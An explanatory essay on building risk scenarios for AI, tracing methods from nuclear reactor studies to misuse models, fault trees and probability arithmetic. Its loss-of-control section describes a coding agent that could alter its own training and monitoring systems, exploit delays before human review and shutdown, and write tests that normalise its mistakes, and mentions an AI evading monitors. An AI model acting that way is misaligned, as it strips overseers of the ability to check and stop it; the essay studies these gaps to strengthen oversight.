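# Scenario Building in AI Risk Analysis: From Causal Scenarios to Probability Estimates

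## What a risk scenario is and why AI risks need one

Scenario building in AI risk analysis is a way to estimate harms from artificial intelligence that have never happened. An analyst writes a causal scenario, a sequence of events that leads from a hazard to a harm, with each event making the next possible. The hazard is a source of possible harm, such as a dangerous capability of an AI model. The harm is the resulting damage, measured in a stated unit such as dollars or deaths. Experts then assign numbers to the steps, and a calculation combines them into an estimate for the whole scenario.

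A car insurer doesn't need a risk scenario because it can count past crashes. AI risks need one because there are no past cases to count of harms such as a criminal group using an AI model to shut down a country's hospitals. Nuclear engineers developed much of scenario building in the 1970s to study reactor accidents that had not happened either, and AI researchers would recognise their arguments about the method.

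### Three questions

Much of this work starts from a definition by two risk analysts with a background in nuclear safety. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, argued that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be if it did. The answer takes the form of a table. Each row holds a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk is the entire table:

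R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Kaplan and Garrick objected to the common formula "risk is probability times consequence". Suppose one scenario has a 1 in 10 chance of costing $1 million and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance of costing $1 billion. Both average $100,000, but hardly anyone would treat them alike. Kaplan and Garrick preferred to sort the scenarios by damage, add up the probabilities starting from the worst, and plot the chance of exceeding each level of damage. This matters for AI because the cases people fear most are improbable but enormously damaging, and an average doesn't distinguish them from likelier, milder ones.

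The definition also separates hazard from risk. The ocean is a hazard, and the risk of crossing it is much greater in a rowboat than in a liner. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, apply the same distinction to AI companies' tests of their models. A test score measures a capability, which is a hazard. It doesn't measure who would use the capability, against whom, or how the damage would follow, so it can only be an input to a risk estimate.

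Analysts need to define a scenario before estimating its probability, because a probability has to refer to a specific event. The question "How likely is an AI catastrophe?" has no answer until someone specifies what counts as a catastrophe, by what date and by what route. Two experts who answer "1%" and "20%" may have different events in mind. They would be estimating the same event if the question were "How likely is it that a criminal group will use an AI model in an attack on a hospital network within the next year and cause at least $10 million in damage?", and someone could later check whose estimate was closer.

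Any such table may omit a dangerous scenario because nobody thought of it. Kaplan and Garrick answered this objection by adding a row called "other". They estimated its probability using Bayes' theorem (the rule for revising a probability given new evidence) and the fact that no such event has occurred so far. They conceded that this looks like a trick. It does force the analyst to estimate the probability of the omitted scenarios, but where experience is short, the estimate will mostly reflect the analyst's starting assumption. The analyst also has no basis for estimating the damage from an unimagined event.

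### The planner's scenario

Corporate and military planners use the word "scenario" differently, to mean a picture of a possible future, such as a world in 2035 where three companies own all the advanced AI. They typically write several and ask how a strategy would fare in each. They often assign no probabilities to these scenarios, sometimes on purpose, because probabilities would tempt readers to prepare only for the most likely one.

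Vivid detail helps a planner's scenario because it makes readers take the future seriously. But each condition added to a causal scenario can only lower its probability or leave it unchanged, even if it makes the story more believable. Touzet and colleagues treat risk modelling as a causal scenario combined with an estimate. The scenario specifies which part of the danger the estimate covers, and the estimate is needed to weigh one scenario against another.

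### What the numbers mean

The probability of an event that has never happened cannot come from counting past cases. Kaplan and Garrick used "frequency" for the result of repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of belief. To give degrees of belief a fixed meaning, they imagined a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. Someone who gives an event a probability of 0.632 is as confident that it will happen as they are of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower. In Kaplan and Garrick's view, when data are scarce, "there is nothing else one can do but use probability."

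They added that two rational people with the same evidence must arrive at the same number. Real experts do not meet this ideal.

Degrees of belief have to cover two kinds of uncertainty. The next toss of a coin known to be fair is uncertain because of chance variation, which no amount of study will reduce. With a bent coin, we also don't know how often it lands heads. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, and tossing the coin a few hundred times will reduce it. Kaplan and Garrick handled the two together by putting a probability on a frequency, as in "90% confident that this happens no more than once in a hundred years".

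Whether a particular fraudulent message reaches a careless employee is largely chance, but uncertainty about how much a given AI model helps the fraudster is epistemic, meaning it comes from a lack of knowledge. Touzet and colleagues think most of the uncertainty about advanced AI is epistemic, because there is little historical data and outsiders have limited access to the models. They also stress that developers "grow" these systems from data and computing power instead of designing them part by part, so even the developer has no complete blueprint.

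Some writers doubt that a probability is always the right way to express ignorance. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" only for cases where people can measure the odds, and "uncertainty" for the rest. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), gave the modern definition of deep uncertainty as a situation in which experts do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities, or the value of the outcomes. Much of AI risk fits that description. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, observe that experts on catastrophic AI risk dispute both the structure of the scenarios and the values that go into them. An analyst can always assign a probability under such conditions, but that does not mean anyone should act on it, and one school prefers to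 plan without probabilities.

### How little a quiet record proves

It is tempting to answer all this by pointing out that nothing terrible has happened yet. How much that is worth can be worked out exactly, under simple assumptions. Suppose that events arrive independently at a constant rate of λ per year. The chance of seeing none in *n* years is then e^(−λn). Setting this equal to 5% and solving for the rate gives

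λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

If no event occurs in n years, the 95% upper bound on the annual rate is 3/n, because any higher rate would have produced at least one event with more than 95% probability. Fifty years without an event therefore rule out only rates above about 6% a year. The true rate could still be zero or one event every twenty years. Lowering the bound to one in a thousand by waiting would take 3,000 years without an event.

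The record for capable AI is much shorter. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and four years without a given catastrophe give an upper bound of 0.75 events a year, which rules out almost nothing. The record doesn't fully support even that bound, because the formula assumes that the rate is the same every year. The models of 2026 can do things that those of 2022 could not, so the early years without a catastrophe are weak evidence about the present rate.

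### The Reactor Safety Study

American nuclear officials faced the same difficulty. A 1957 government study estimated that the worst reactor accident would cause 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in damage, but offered little more than a poll of experts on how likely it was. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes how the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, tried to do better in the 1960s. One contractor had so little operating data that it could rule out only rates above one major accident per 500 years of running a reactor. Another estimate ranged from one in 100 million to one in 10 quadrillion per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). The commission's staff judged these estimates useless.

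In 1972 the commission asked Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead the study. Stephen Hanauer, the adviser who interviewed him, wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The study took three years, 60 people and about $4 million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had by then taken over reactor regulation, published it in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, usually called WASH-1400 after its document number.

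Nobody had data on meltdowns, but data existed on pumps, valves and operators' mistakes. Rasmussen's team used two kinds of diagram to estimate the probability of a meltdown from these data. An event tree begins with an initiating event, such as a broken pipe, and branches forward as each safety system works or fails. A fault tree begins with an unwanted event, such as the failure of one of those systems, and works back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. The fault trees supplied probabilities for the branches of the event trees.

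The team estimated that a core melt would occur about once in 20,000 reactor-years, with a stated uncertainty of a factor of five either way. American commercial reactors of this type had by then run for some 200 reactor-years without a melt. By the 3/n rule, that record excluded only rates above about one melt in 67 reactor-years. The team's estimate was 300 times lower than that limit, and the entire difference came from the trees and the numbers in them.

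The result surprised the people who had commissioned it. According to Wellock, regulators had long assumed that a meltdown was a one-in-a-million event, and the estimated probability was far higher. The main contributors were small leaks, human error, and single causes that disable several systems at once, whereas regulators had concentrated on large, dramatic failures. The executive summary was more reassuring. It put a nearby resident's chance of dying in a reactor accident at one in five billion per year, and it compared the danger from 100 reactors with that from meteorites.

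Critics objected to the study so strongly that the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) called the method sound in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. They could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but were certain that it had understated their uncertainty.

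One of their examples shows how that could happen. The team needed the chance that three neighbouring control rods would all fail. If the rods fail independently, each with a chance of one in 10,000, the answer is one in a trillion. If one in every hundred single-rod failures causes the other two rods to fail as well, the answer is one in a million. The team had no good way to choose between these models, so it took the geometric mean, one in a billion. An ordinary average would have been close to one in a million, hundreds of times higher, so the choice of average in effect decided the result.

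The reviewers were fairly lenient about the use of expert judgement. They noted that the team had asked for judgements about individual steps, mostly from people who knew that kind of equipment, rather than guesses at the probability of a core melt. They compared such judgements to the final odds at a racetrack, which match the results well over the long run. But they worried about steps that nobody had experience with. One reviewer, Frank von Hippel, went further and doubted that the method could ever give high confidence that the chance of a melt was well below the limit set by experience.

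Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* compared the Lewis review with earlier ones from the electricity industry's research institute. It concluded that the study's average was probably 12 times too high and that its error bars were too narrow by a factor of 13. The reviewers therefore disagreed about whether the estimate was too high or too low, but agreed that the study understated its uncertainty.

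In a policy statement of January 1979, the NRC (1979) withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer regarded the figure for overall accident risk as reliable. The statement did not reject the whole study, though people often remember it that way. It supported wider use of the method, and the staff could still use it to compare one accident sequence with another.

Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania suffered a partial meltdown. A small loss of coolant and operator error were central to the accident, and WASH-1400 had listed both among the main contributors to risk. In *The Reactor Safety Study*, a shorter history written for the regulator, the NRC, Wellock credits the accident with rescuing the method. Commissions of inquiry called for more risk assessment, and by 1982 the NRC's chairman was describing it as important to licensing and new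 reactor design. In 1989 a draft NRC report updated and extended WASH-1400, using five American plants. The NRC says the method now plays a major role in its regulation.

The accident at Three Mile Island showed that the study had identified the right weak points, but a single accident could neither confirm nor refute the estimate of one in 20,000.

### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Advocates of quantitative AI risk analysis like to cite this history, which shows that a badly received first attempt can lead to something useful. But a reactor is much easier to analyse than an AI system. It has a list of parts, and engineers can test many of them to see how often they fail. Rasmussen's team could also argue that a large release of radioactivity requires the fuel to melt, so all the serious paths run through one physical event. AI risks have no such event in common. Jackson and colleagues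 point out that analysts in nuclear power and aerospace can specify and bound the ways a system fails, but cannot do so for general-purpose AI systems working in open-ended settings.

Deliberate harm is a further difficulty. WASH-1400 left out sabotage on the grounds that nobody could estimate its probability with any confidence, and Lewis and colleagues agreed with that decision. Yet many of the AI scenarios that worry governments begin with someone who intends harm. Analysts of AI misuse are therefore trying to estimate a kind of risk that the reactor analysts chose to leave out, and von Hippel's doubt applies more strongly to them than to Rasmussen.

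In rough outline, analysts applying the method to AI choose a few scenarios and break each into risk factors, such as the number of attackers or the chance that a step succeeds. They estimate the baseline risk, which is the risk if AI gave no meaningful help. Then they pick risk indicators, usually scores on capability tests, and ask experts how much a model with a given score would change each factor. This change is called the uplift. Finally, they combine the factors to calculate a range of possible harm, which they check and revise as the models improve.

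## Choosing scenarios and tracing the path from hazard to harm

Nobody can list every way AI might cause harm, so an analyst has to choose which scenarios to model. If the analyst leaves out a harm, the estimate will not account for it, however careful the later arithmetic is.

### A grid of attackers, targets and attacks

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI, gives the most explicit procedure for choosing scenarios. It divides misuse by actor, target and type of attack. For cyber attacks, it takes each list from an existing classification so that other teams can repeat the exercise. The actors come from a five-level scale by RAND, an American research institute, which runs from hobbyists to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The targets are sectors on the American and British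 governments' lists of critical infrastructure, such as healthcare, finance and transport. The types of attack come from Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), who studied more than 12,000 real incidents involving AI.

Together the lists give 560 combinations, which Murray and colleagues narrow down in two passes. First they keep combinations that have been common in the past and drop implausible ones, such as a hobbyist attacking a well-guarded defence target. Then they look for the scenarios in which AI would make the most difference. AI could improve the quality of an attack by supplying skills the attackers lack, increase the quantity by letting them do the same thing to far more victims, or make a new kind of attack possible, for instance by overwhelming a defence that used to be sufficient. Security experts review the choices along the way.

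These rules leave a lot to judgement. They include no scores or cut-offs, so a second team could start from the same 560 combinations and choose a different set. The rules also conflict, because historical prevalence favours attacks that criminals already carry out without AI, while novelty favours attacks that nobody has seen.

Murray and colleagues concede that, in practice, their selection leaned towards scenarios familiar from history. As an example of what this could miss, they describe an AI agent attacking autonomous vehicles with a self-spreading AI program. RAND's scale ranks human groups, so the grid doesn't include this attacker, and no pruning rule could have kept the scenario in.

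They argue that novel scenarios will probably make up a small part of the risk because the estimates cover only the next 12 months. That may well be right for common cybercrime, but it is an assumption about scenarios that the procedure set aside, and it becomes less plausible the faster AI changes what attackers can do.

### Starting from the AI system instead

The grid has a second gap, which is that every combination needs an attacker. It cannot produce an accident. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, avoid this by starting from the AI system and working outwards. They sort its features, which they call aspects, into four categories:

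- capabilities, such as planning
- domain knowledge, such as expertise in biology
- affordances, meaning what its surroundings let it do, such as using the internet
- impact domains, meaning the places where harm would land, such as people's health or public institutions

Beneath these categories lie four further levels of detail, ending in individual hazards.

The assessor takes one aspect at a time, holds everything else fixed, imagines that aspect at the highest level plausible for the system, and asks what new harms become possible. Wisakanto and colleagues call this bottleneck analysis. The assessor also asks what would follow if the AI did something harmful well or something useful badly. These can combine, as when a system that plans well but misunderstands a safety rule competently carries out an unsafe plan. Finally, the assessor considers aspects together, because strong reasoning,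 knowledge of computer security and privileged access to a network might jointly permit an attack that any two of them would not.

This search is much wider than the grid and produces far more material. Murray and colleagues call the resulting choice of scenarios "systematic, but potentially overwhelming". Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off and prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. Assessors place each scenario in broad bands of likelihood and severity instead of attempting exact figures. A deep assessment still takes more time and expertise than many organisations can spare.

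Even in the wider search, assessors may anchor on the list's categories and examples, which is an acknowledged limitation of the method. The most detailed levels of the list draw partly on known failures and published incidents, so assessors will most easily find hazards that somebody has already described.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, doesn't search so much as sort. He takes six catastrophic risks that people commonly discuss and describes each along seven dimensions. Two of the six show how the scheme works:

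| Dimension | What it asks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Geopolitical conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Does anyone mean to cause harm? | Yes | No |
| Competency | Does the AI cause harm by succeeding or by failing? | By succeeding | Varies |
| Entity | Do humans or AIs act? | Humans | Varies |
| Polarity | Is there one agent or many? | One | Varies |
| Linearity | Do causes follow in a line, or through feedback and cascades? | In a line | Through feedback and cascades |
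| Reach | Does the harm spread beyond those involved? | No | Yes |
| Order | Is the harm direct, or a consequence of an earlier effect? | Direct | A consequence |

The labels are useful because each suggests countermeasures. For example, a company can check who its customers are if somebody intends harm, and someone needs to map the interactions if many agents are involved. Some labels are debatable, and Chin acknowledges that the dimensions are subjective. He describes the reach of a biological weapon as internal, meaning that the harm stays mostly with those involved in the activity, but most victims of an epidemic would have had no part in it.

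Chin then draws a pathway map for each risk, a flowchart from hazard through event to consequence. In the biological case, a company releases an AI tool for biological design, a malicious person uses it to help make and release a biological agent, and people fall ill. The map shows where someone could step in, from limiting the tool at the start to containing the outbreak at the end. It is easy to read and a reasonable first draft of a causal scenario. But Chin gives only one scenario for each risk and no probabilities, and he deliberately limited his list to risks that were already much discussed.

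### Why a basket of scenarios is not the total risk

Suppose an analyst's chosen scenarios add up to $60 million of expected damage a year. The total is $120 million if they cover half of the real danger, and $1.2 billion if they cover a twentieth. The analyst cannot determine which is closer with any of the three methods. Jackson and colleagues report that the field has no objective test for when a set of scenarios is sufficient, and that coverage is partial even in cybersecurity, where the classifications are comparatively mature.

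The experts at their workshop concluded that many current models may give only a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound is useful for comparing countermeasures or finding the main routes to harm, but much less useful for certifying that a system is safe, which requires an upper bound. Even the lower bound holds only if the estimates for the chosen scenarios are not too high. The sum is also wrong if scenarios overlap, because the same hospital attack is then counted twice.

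Murray and colleagues want regulators to be able to compare such estimates with a risk threshold. They write that an analyst must first work out how each modelled scenario relates to the broader category it represents. In the example above, this means estimating the missing share, which is the least developed part of the procedure.

Wisakanto and colleagues summarize risk by reporting the highest level that any scenario reached, rather than adding scenarios up, so that milder scenarios cannot dilute the worst one. The drawback is that a system with one scenario at that level gets the same headline result as a system with fifty, although the second is surely more dangerous. A separate table in their workbook shows the difference by counting the scenarios at each level of severity and likelihood.

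### Drawing the path as a tree

After choosing a scenario, the analyst sets out how the harm would come about. The usual tools are still the fault trees and event trees that Rasmussen's team used for reactors.

A fault tree starts from the harm and joins causes with logical gates. The event above an AND gate happens only if everything below it happens. The event above an OR gate happens if at least one thing below it does. Here is a small tree for data extortion, in which criminals steal a company's confidential data and demand money for not publishing it:

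```
The company loses at least $1 million
└─ AND
   ├─ The criminals hold confidential data
   │  └─ OR
   │     ├─ AND
   │     │  ├─ The criminals get into the network
   │     │  │  └─ OR
   │     │  │     ├─ A: they deceive an employee
   │     │  │     └─ B: they exploit a technical weakness
   │     │  └─ C: nobody stops them removing the data
   │     └─ D: an insider hands the data over
   └─ The theft leads to a large loss
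      └─ OR
         ├─ E: the company pays a ransom
         └─ F: the criminals publish the data
```

A cut set is a set of events that together suffice for the harm. It is minimal if removing any event from it would prevent the harm. To find the minimal cut sets, start with the ways in which the criminals can come to hold the data: A with C, B with C, or D alone. Each of these has to combine with E or with F, which gives six sets:

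- A, C, E
- A, C, F
- B, C, E
- B, C, F
- D, E
- D, F

The set A, C, D, E would also produce the loss, but it isn't minimal, because D and E are enough without the others.

The list shows more clearly than a written story what each defence would block and where AI might matter. Stopping the removal of data (C) breaks four of the six sets but leaves both insider routes open. No event appears in all six sets, so no single defence closes every route, but blocking both C and D would, as would blocking both E and F. The short sets are not necessarily the most likely, since disloyal insiders may be rare. If a model helps criminals write convincing messages, it raises the chance of A, and so of the two sets that contain it, but has little effect on the two that begin with an insider.

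The tree is also incomplete. For example, it omits the possibility that criminals falsely claim to have stolen data and a frightened company pays. Analysts can allow for such gaps with a leak term, a small probability that the harm has a cause missing from the tree. Kaplan and Garrick's "other" row serves the same purpose. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the leak term is important but set it to zero for simplicity, which lowers the estimate. Reviewers may not catch the omissions either, because people tend to overlook branches that a tree lacks.

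Murray and colleagues add a third gate, CHOICE, for mutually exclusive alternatives. An attacker who picks one way of removing the data may be unable to try another without risking discovery. Modeling this with an ordinary OR gate would wrongly give the attacker both attempts.

An event tree runs the other way, from an initial event to its possible outcomes. It might start when the criminals get into the network, then branch on whether the company stops them removing data, whether it pays the ransom if they succeed, and whether they publish the data if it doesn't pay. These branches lead to four endings: a clean-up bill, a ransom, the costs of a public leak, or a theft with no further consequences. Each ending has its own probability and damage, so it fills one row of Kaplan and Garrick's table. The fault tree has a single harm at the top, so it doesn't distinguish between losses of different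 sizes above $1 million.

A bow-tie diagram joins a fault tree and an event tree at a knot, which is an event from the middle of the story, here "the criminals hold confidential data". The fault tree's causes branch out to the left, and the event tree's consequences branch out to the right. The analyst then marks barriers on the lines. Staff training and network monitoring go on the left because they make the theft less likely, while a plan for responding to leaks goes on the right because it limits the damage. Companies often use bow-ties without numbers to show who is responsible for each barrier.

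Wisakanto and colleagues recommend tracing AI risks both forwards from what a system can do and backwards from the harm, then comparing the results. Between steps, they also ask how a risk might grow or change as it spreads through society. In one of their examples, an AI system makes biased medical diagnoses. The small harms accumulate, other hospitals adopt similar systems that disadvantage the same patients, and medical practice adapts until it relies on the systems. An analyst can draw this as a chain of steps, but there is rarely good data for the later ones. Wisakanto and colleagues expect most estimates of such steps to rest on expert judgement, and some to remain purely qualitative.

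### How finely to divide a scenario

An analyst can always divide an event in a tree further, but has to stop somewhere. For example, "they deceive an employee" could become "they find a suitable employee", "they write a convincing message" and "the employee acts on it".

Murray and colleagues start with three quantities: how often someone sets the scenario in motion, how likely it is to succeed, and how much damage it does if it succeeds. For misuse they split the first into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes per year, because AI could affect these separately. It might tempt new people into crime, and it might also let existing criminals work faster. They divide the chance of success most finely of all, since it contains the most information about where defences or new tests of AI models would help. Five rules guide the splitting:

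- Keep dividing until an expert could estimate each step and the steps cover every way in which AI might help.
- Avoid steps whose outcome would send the attacker down a different path.
- Leave out anything that helps the attacker but isn't necessary for success.
- Leave out a step if it would fail for the same reason as an earlier one.
- Don't divide a step if choosing the parts would introduce more error than asking about the whole.

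The fourth rule prevents double counting. Suppose an attack succeeds half the time, depending only on whether a guard is awake, and the analyst splits it into two steps, "enter the building" and "reach the safe". If an expert thinks of the same guard both times and answers 50% for each step, the model will give 25% instead of 50%.

The fifth rule applies mostly where records show how often something happens but not how it happens. For example, an expert may know roughly how often state-backed hackers get into the networks they target. That figure includes every method they use, even methods the expert has never heard of. If the analyst replaces it with a list of methods, the estimate leaves out any method missing from the list.

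So finer detail can make a model less accurate, even though each question becomes easier to answer. It can also make experts' answers harder to combine. When asked about a narrow step, one expert may picture a patient attacker and another a hurried one, and their combined answers may not match any attack that could happen. If the question is about the overall outcome, it matters less that the experts imagine different routes to it.

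More detailed models also take more work to build. These models often contain tens of quantities, and Murray and colleagues need estimates of most of them at about five levels of AI capability. A single model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and the field in question, and few people do. Jackson and colleagues add that the number of possible connections grows faster than the number of quantities. Five quantities form ten pairs that might rise and fall together, and ten quantities form 45. Most current risk models ignore these connections, although an AI model that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at others. Participants in their workshop doubted that the available data justified very detailed models, which can look more precise than they are.

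Still, a model can be too coarse. Experts have little to reason about when asked "How likely is this attack to succeed with AI?", and their answer doesn't show which defence to strengthen. Tests of AI models usually measure narrow skills, which an analyst can match to a narrow step more easily than to an entire attack. Murray and colleagues give no formula for the right level of detail, which probably differs between steps of the same scenario.

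### Loss of control

The data-extortion tree was easy to draw because someone sets out to do harm and has to complete certain steps. Loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop AI systems, may lack both features.

Chin separates a sudden form from a gradual one. In the sudden form, a superintelligent AI (one far more capable than people) takes actions that lead to human extinction. Chin observes that people who worry about this outcome mostly argue that it would follow by default from building such a system and seldom spell out the physical steps, so he had to base his pathway map on a work of fiction. In the gradual form, AI systems take over more and more work until people cannot earn a living and lose their say over their own lives. Many systems contribute to this, nobody has to intend it, and it has no specific starting date.

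Loss of control also has no baseline, because it cannot happen without AI. Murray and colleagues mention the difficulty briefly and still intend their method to cover loss of control, but they have tested it mainly on cyber attacks.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, think that this cannot be done for loss of control, at least for now, because "every stage of this pipeline breaks down". There is no accepted way to divide the path into quantifiable steps, no catastrophic case has occurred, and tests of whether AI models are inclined to misbehave are too immature to serve as inputs. One of the four authors works at SaferAI, so the two sides of this disagreement are fairly close.

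The absence of past cases is the weakest of these reasons, because Rasmussen's team had no meltdowns to count either. But the team could divide a meltdown into failures of known parts, so the first reason matters most.

### A different question: who is in control?

Carlucci and colleagues turned to methods that engineers developed for accidents in which no part breaks. The main one is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a problem of control. It has four steps. First, the analyst lists the losses to avoid and the states of the system that could lead to them. Second, the analyst draws a diagram of who controls what, showing the commands that pass down and the information that comes back up. Third, the analyst asks when it would be dangerous to withhold each command, give it, give it at the wrong time, stop it too soon, or continue it too long. Fourth, the analyst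 works out why each of these dangerous cases might happen.

The study applied STPA to an AI agent that writes code inside the company that developed it. This case is important because such an agent may be able to change the systems that train, test and monitor it. Carlucci and colleagues reconstructed a typical company from public documents, mostly by Anthropic and OpenAI, and assumed that it already monitors its agents and has people review their code. They defined loss of control narrowly, as a state in which people can no longer reliably limit, check, undo or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

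They listed six losses, including the loss of human control over the company's own code and infrastructure, and eight dangerous states, such as safeguards that no longer match what the model can do. Their diagram has three controllers: a safety team, a software engineer and the agent itself, which counts as a controller because it acts on the company's code. The controllers can give seven commands in total, and they found 22 ways these commands could be unsafe. A language model then proposed about 250 explanations. These were too detailed to use, so a second instance of the model grouped them into 35 general types.

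One unsafe command is a shutdown order that arrives after the agent has caused harm. The safety team may have recognised the danger but needed approval first, or the warning may have been waiting in a queue. The public documents suggest that human review starts about 30 minutes after an interaction ends, which is long enough for an agent to take many actions. Harm can therefore occur even when the monitor raises the alarm, the team follows its procedure and the shutdown command works. The order may also come late because the engineer has come to trust the agent and stopped checking its work, or because each controller assumes that another is watching.

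Carlucci and colleagues argue that fault trees, event trees and bow-ties would miss such cases. These diagrams trace an accident to the failure of individual parts and assume a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have. The criticism is partly about how analysts habitually use the diagrams. An analyst can write "the shutdown order arrives too late" in a fault tree, and the reactor study did include human error. But an analyst who is looking for broken parts may never think of a late order, whereas one using STPA routinely checks the timing of every command.

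The study also applies the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, which is used to find problems that arise from ordinary variation in everyday work. Two of its findings are harder to fit into a tree. First, in the study's model, one set of company policies governs the engineers' coding standards, the agent's permissions, the review of its code and the thresholds for alarms. A company under pressure to work faster may relax all of these a little at a time. A tree that treated them as independent safeguards would greatly understate the chance of their failing together, as with the control rods in the reactor study. Second, the agent writes code and tests that become part of the standard for judging its later work, creating a loop in which a mistake it makes consistently can come to look normal. An ordinary tree cannot show this loop because it runs only from causes to effects.

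The study doesn't establish that any of this happens. Carlucci and colleagues worked from published descriptions, without records of what goes on inside the companies, and they say other analysts would plausibly have drawn different diagrams and found different dangers. Relying on a language model may also have skewed which explanations they considered. The resonance method assumes that everyone is doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it doesn't cover an AI that deliberately evades its monitors.

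They also do not rank the dangers because, they argue, without data on how often things go wrong, a ranking would look better founded than it is. This leaves a long list of candidates, without rules like those that cut down the 560 cyber combinations. They leave the task of shortening the list to the developers, who have the necessary records, and suggest reporting some figures to auditors: the share of agents' activity that the company monitors, the time from an alert to an intervention, and the amount of AI-written code for each human reviewer. An analyst could use such figures to estimate the probability of a narrow event, such as a shutdown order arriving too late, even if no one can yet draw a tree for loss of control as a whole.

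## Turning a scenario into a calculation

A tree shows how the steps of a scenario fit together. To get from there to an estimate of harm, an analyst needs a rule for combining the numbers. For misuse, Murray and colleagues multiply four risk factors:

expected harm per year = actors × attempts per actor per year × probability that all steps succeed × harm per success

Take an invented case of data extortion. Twenty criminal groups each make ten attempts a year, or 200 in total. An attempt succeeds if the criminals get into a company's network (probability 0.5), reach its confidential data (0.4) and remove the data without being stopped (0.5). The product of these is 0.1, so about 20 attempts succeed each year. At $200,000 each, the baseline risk is $4 million a year. Now suppose that an AI model helps a little with everything:

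| Risk factor | Baseline | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 20 | 25 | 1.25 |
| Attempts per actor per year | 10 | 14 | 1.40 |
| Probability that all steps succeed | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.165 | 1.65 |
| Harm per success | $200,000 | $220,000 | 1.10 |
| Expected harm per year | $4 million | $12.7 million | 3.18 |

The expected harm more than triples, even though none of the four factors doubles. Errors multiply in the same way. If an expert overestimates each factor by 20%, the result is more than twice what it should be.

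Other analysts divide the equation differently. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, combine actors and attempts into a single yearly number of attacks. This requires one fewer estimate, but it no longer distinguishes an increase in the number of criminals from an increase in attacks per criminal. They also multiply the result by an exposure factor, which is 1 if anyone can use the model through a public interface, lower if the developer restricts access, and possibly higher than 1 if people can download the model and modify it. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, SaferAI's companion to its methodology paper, use no such factor. They assume that attackers have unrestricted access, because determined attackers can currently get around most safeguards.

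### Formulas for the gates

Each gate in a tree has its own formula:

```
AND:     P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ
OR:      P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)
CHOICE:  P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ
```

In the AND formula, each *p* is the chance that a step succeeds given that all the earlier ones did. The OR formula gives the chance that at least one route works, if the attacker can try every route and the routes succeed or fail independently. In the CHOICE formula, each *w* is the share of attackers who pick that option, and the shares add up to 1.

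The probability of each step in the example can be calculated from such gates. Suppose the criminals can get into the network by deceiving an employee (probability 0.375) or by exploiting a technical weakness (probability 0.2). The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5, as in the table. If AI raises the first probability to 0.5 and leaves the second unchanged, the probability of the step rises to 0.6.

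Removing the data is a CHOICE. Suppose 60% of attackers pick a method that works 60% of the time, and the rest pick one that works 35% of the time. The step then succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.5, whereas an OR gate would give 0.74. If AI persuades more attackers to pick the better method, raising their share to 80%, the probability rises to 0.55. Neither method has improved, so a test of how well the AI carries out each method would miss this gain.

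When routes share steps, Murray and colleagues calculate the shared steps once. Calculating each route from start to finish and then combining the totals with the OR formula would give too high a probability, because an attacker who gets in both ways would be counted as having two independent chances at the later steps. Here the route through the employee has a total probability of 0.075 and the technical route 0.04, which would combine to 0.112 instead of 0.1.

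### Dividing the rise among the factors

A defender may want to know how much of the $8.7 million increase came from each factor. Changing one factor at a time doesn't give a single answer, because each factor's effect depends on the values of the others. Raising attempts from 10 to 14 adds $1.6 million to the expected harm if the other three factors stay at the baseline, but $3.6 million if they have already risen.

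Logarithms remove the problem by turning the product into a sum:

ln 1.25 + ln 1.40 + ln 1.65 + ln 1.10 = 0.2231 + 0.3365 + 0.5008 + 0.0953 = 1.1557 = ln 3.18

Each factor's share of the rise is its term divided by the total. The shares are about 19% for actors, 29% for attempts, 43% for the chance of success and 8% for harm per success. The 43% for the chance of success splits in the same way into about 16% for getting in, 19% for reaching the data and 8% for removing it.

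In the cyber paper, Murray and colleagues reach the same formula through Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. A factor's Shapley value is the average amount it adds across all the orders in which the factors could change. Four factors have 24 such orders. On a logarithmic scale the order makes no difference, because raising attempts from 10 to 14 always adds ln 1.40, so the average is also ln 1.40. For any factor with baseline value *B* and value *U* with AI, the Shapley value is ln(*U*/*B*).

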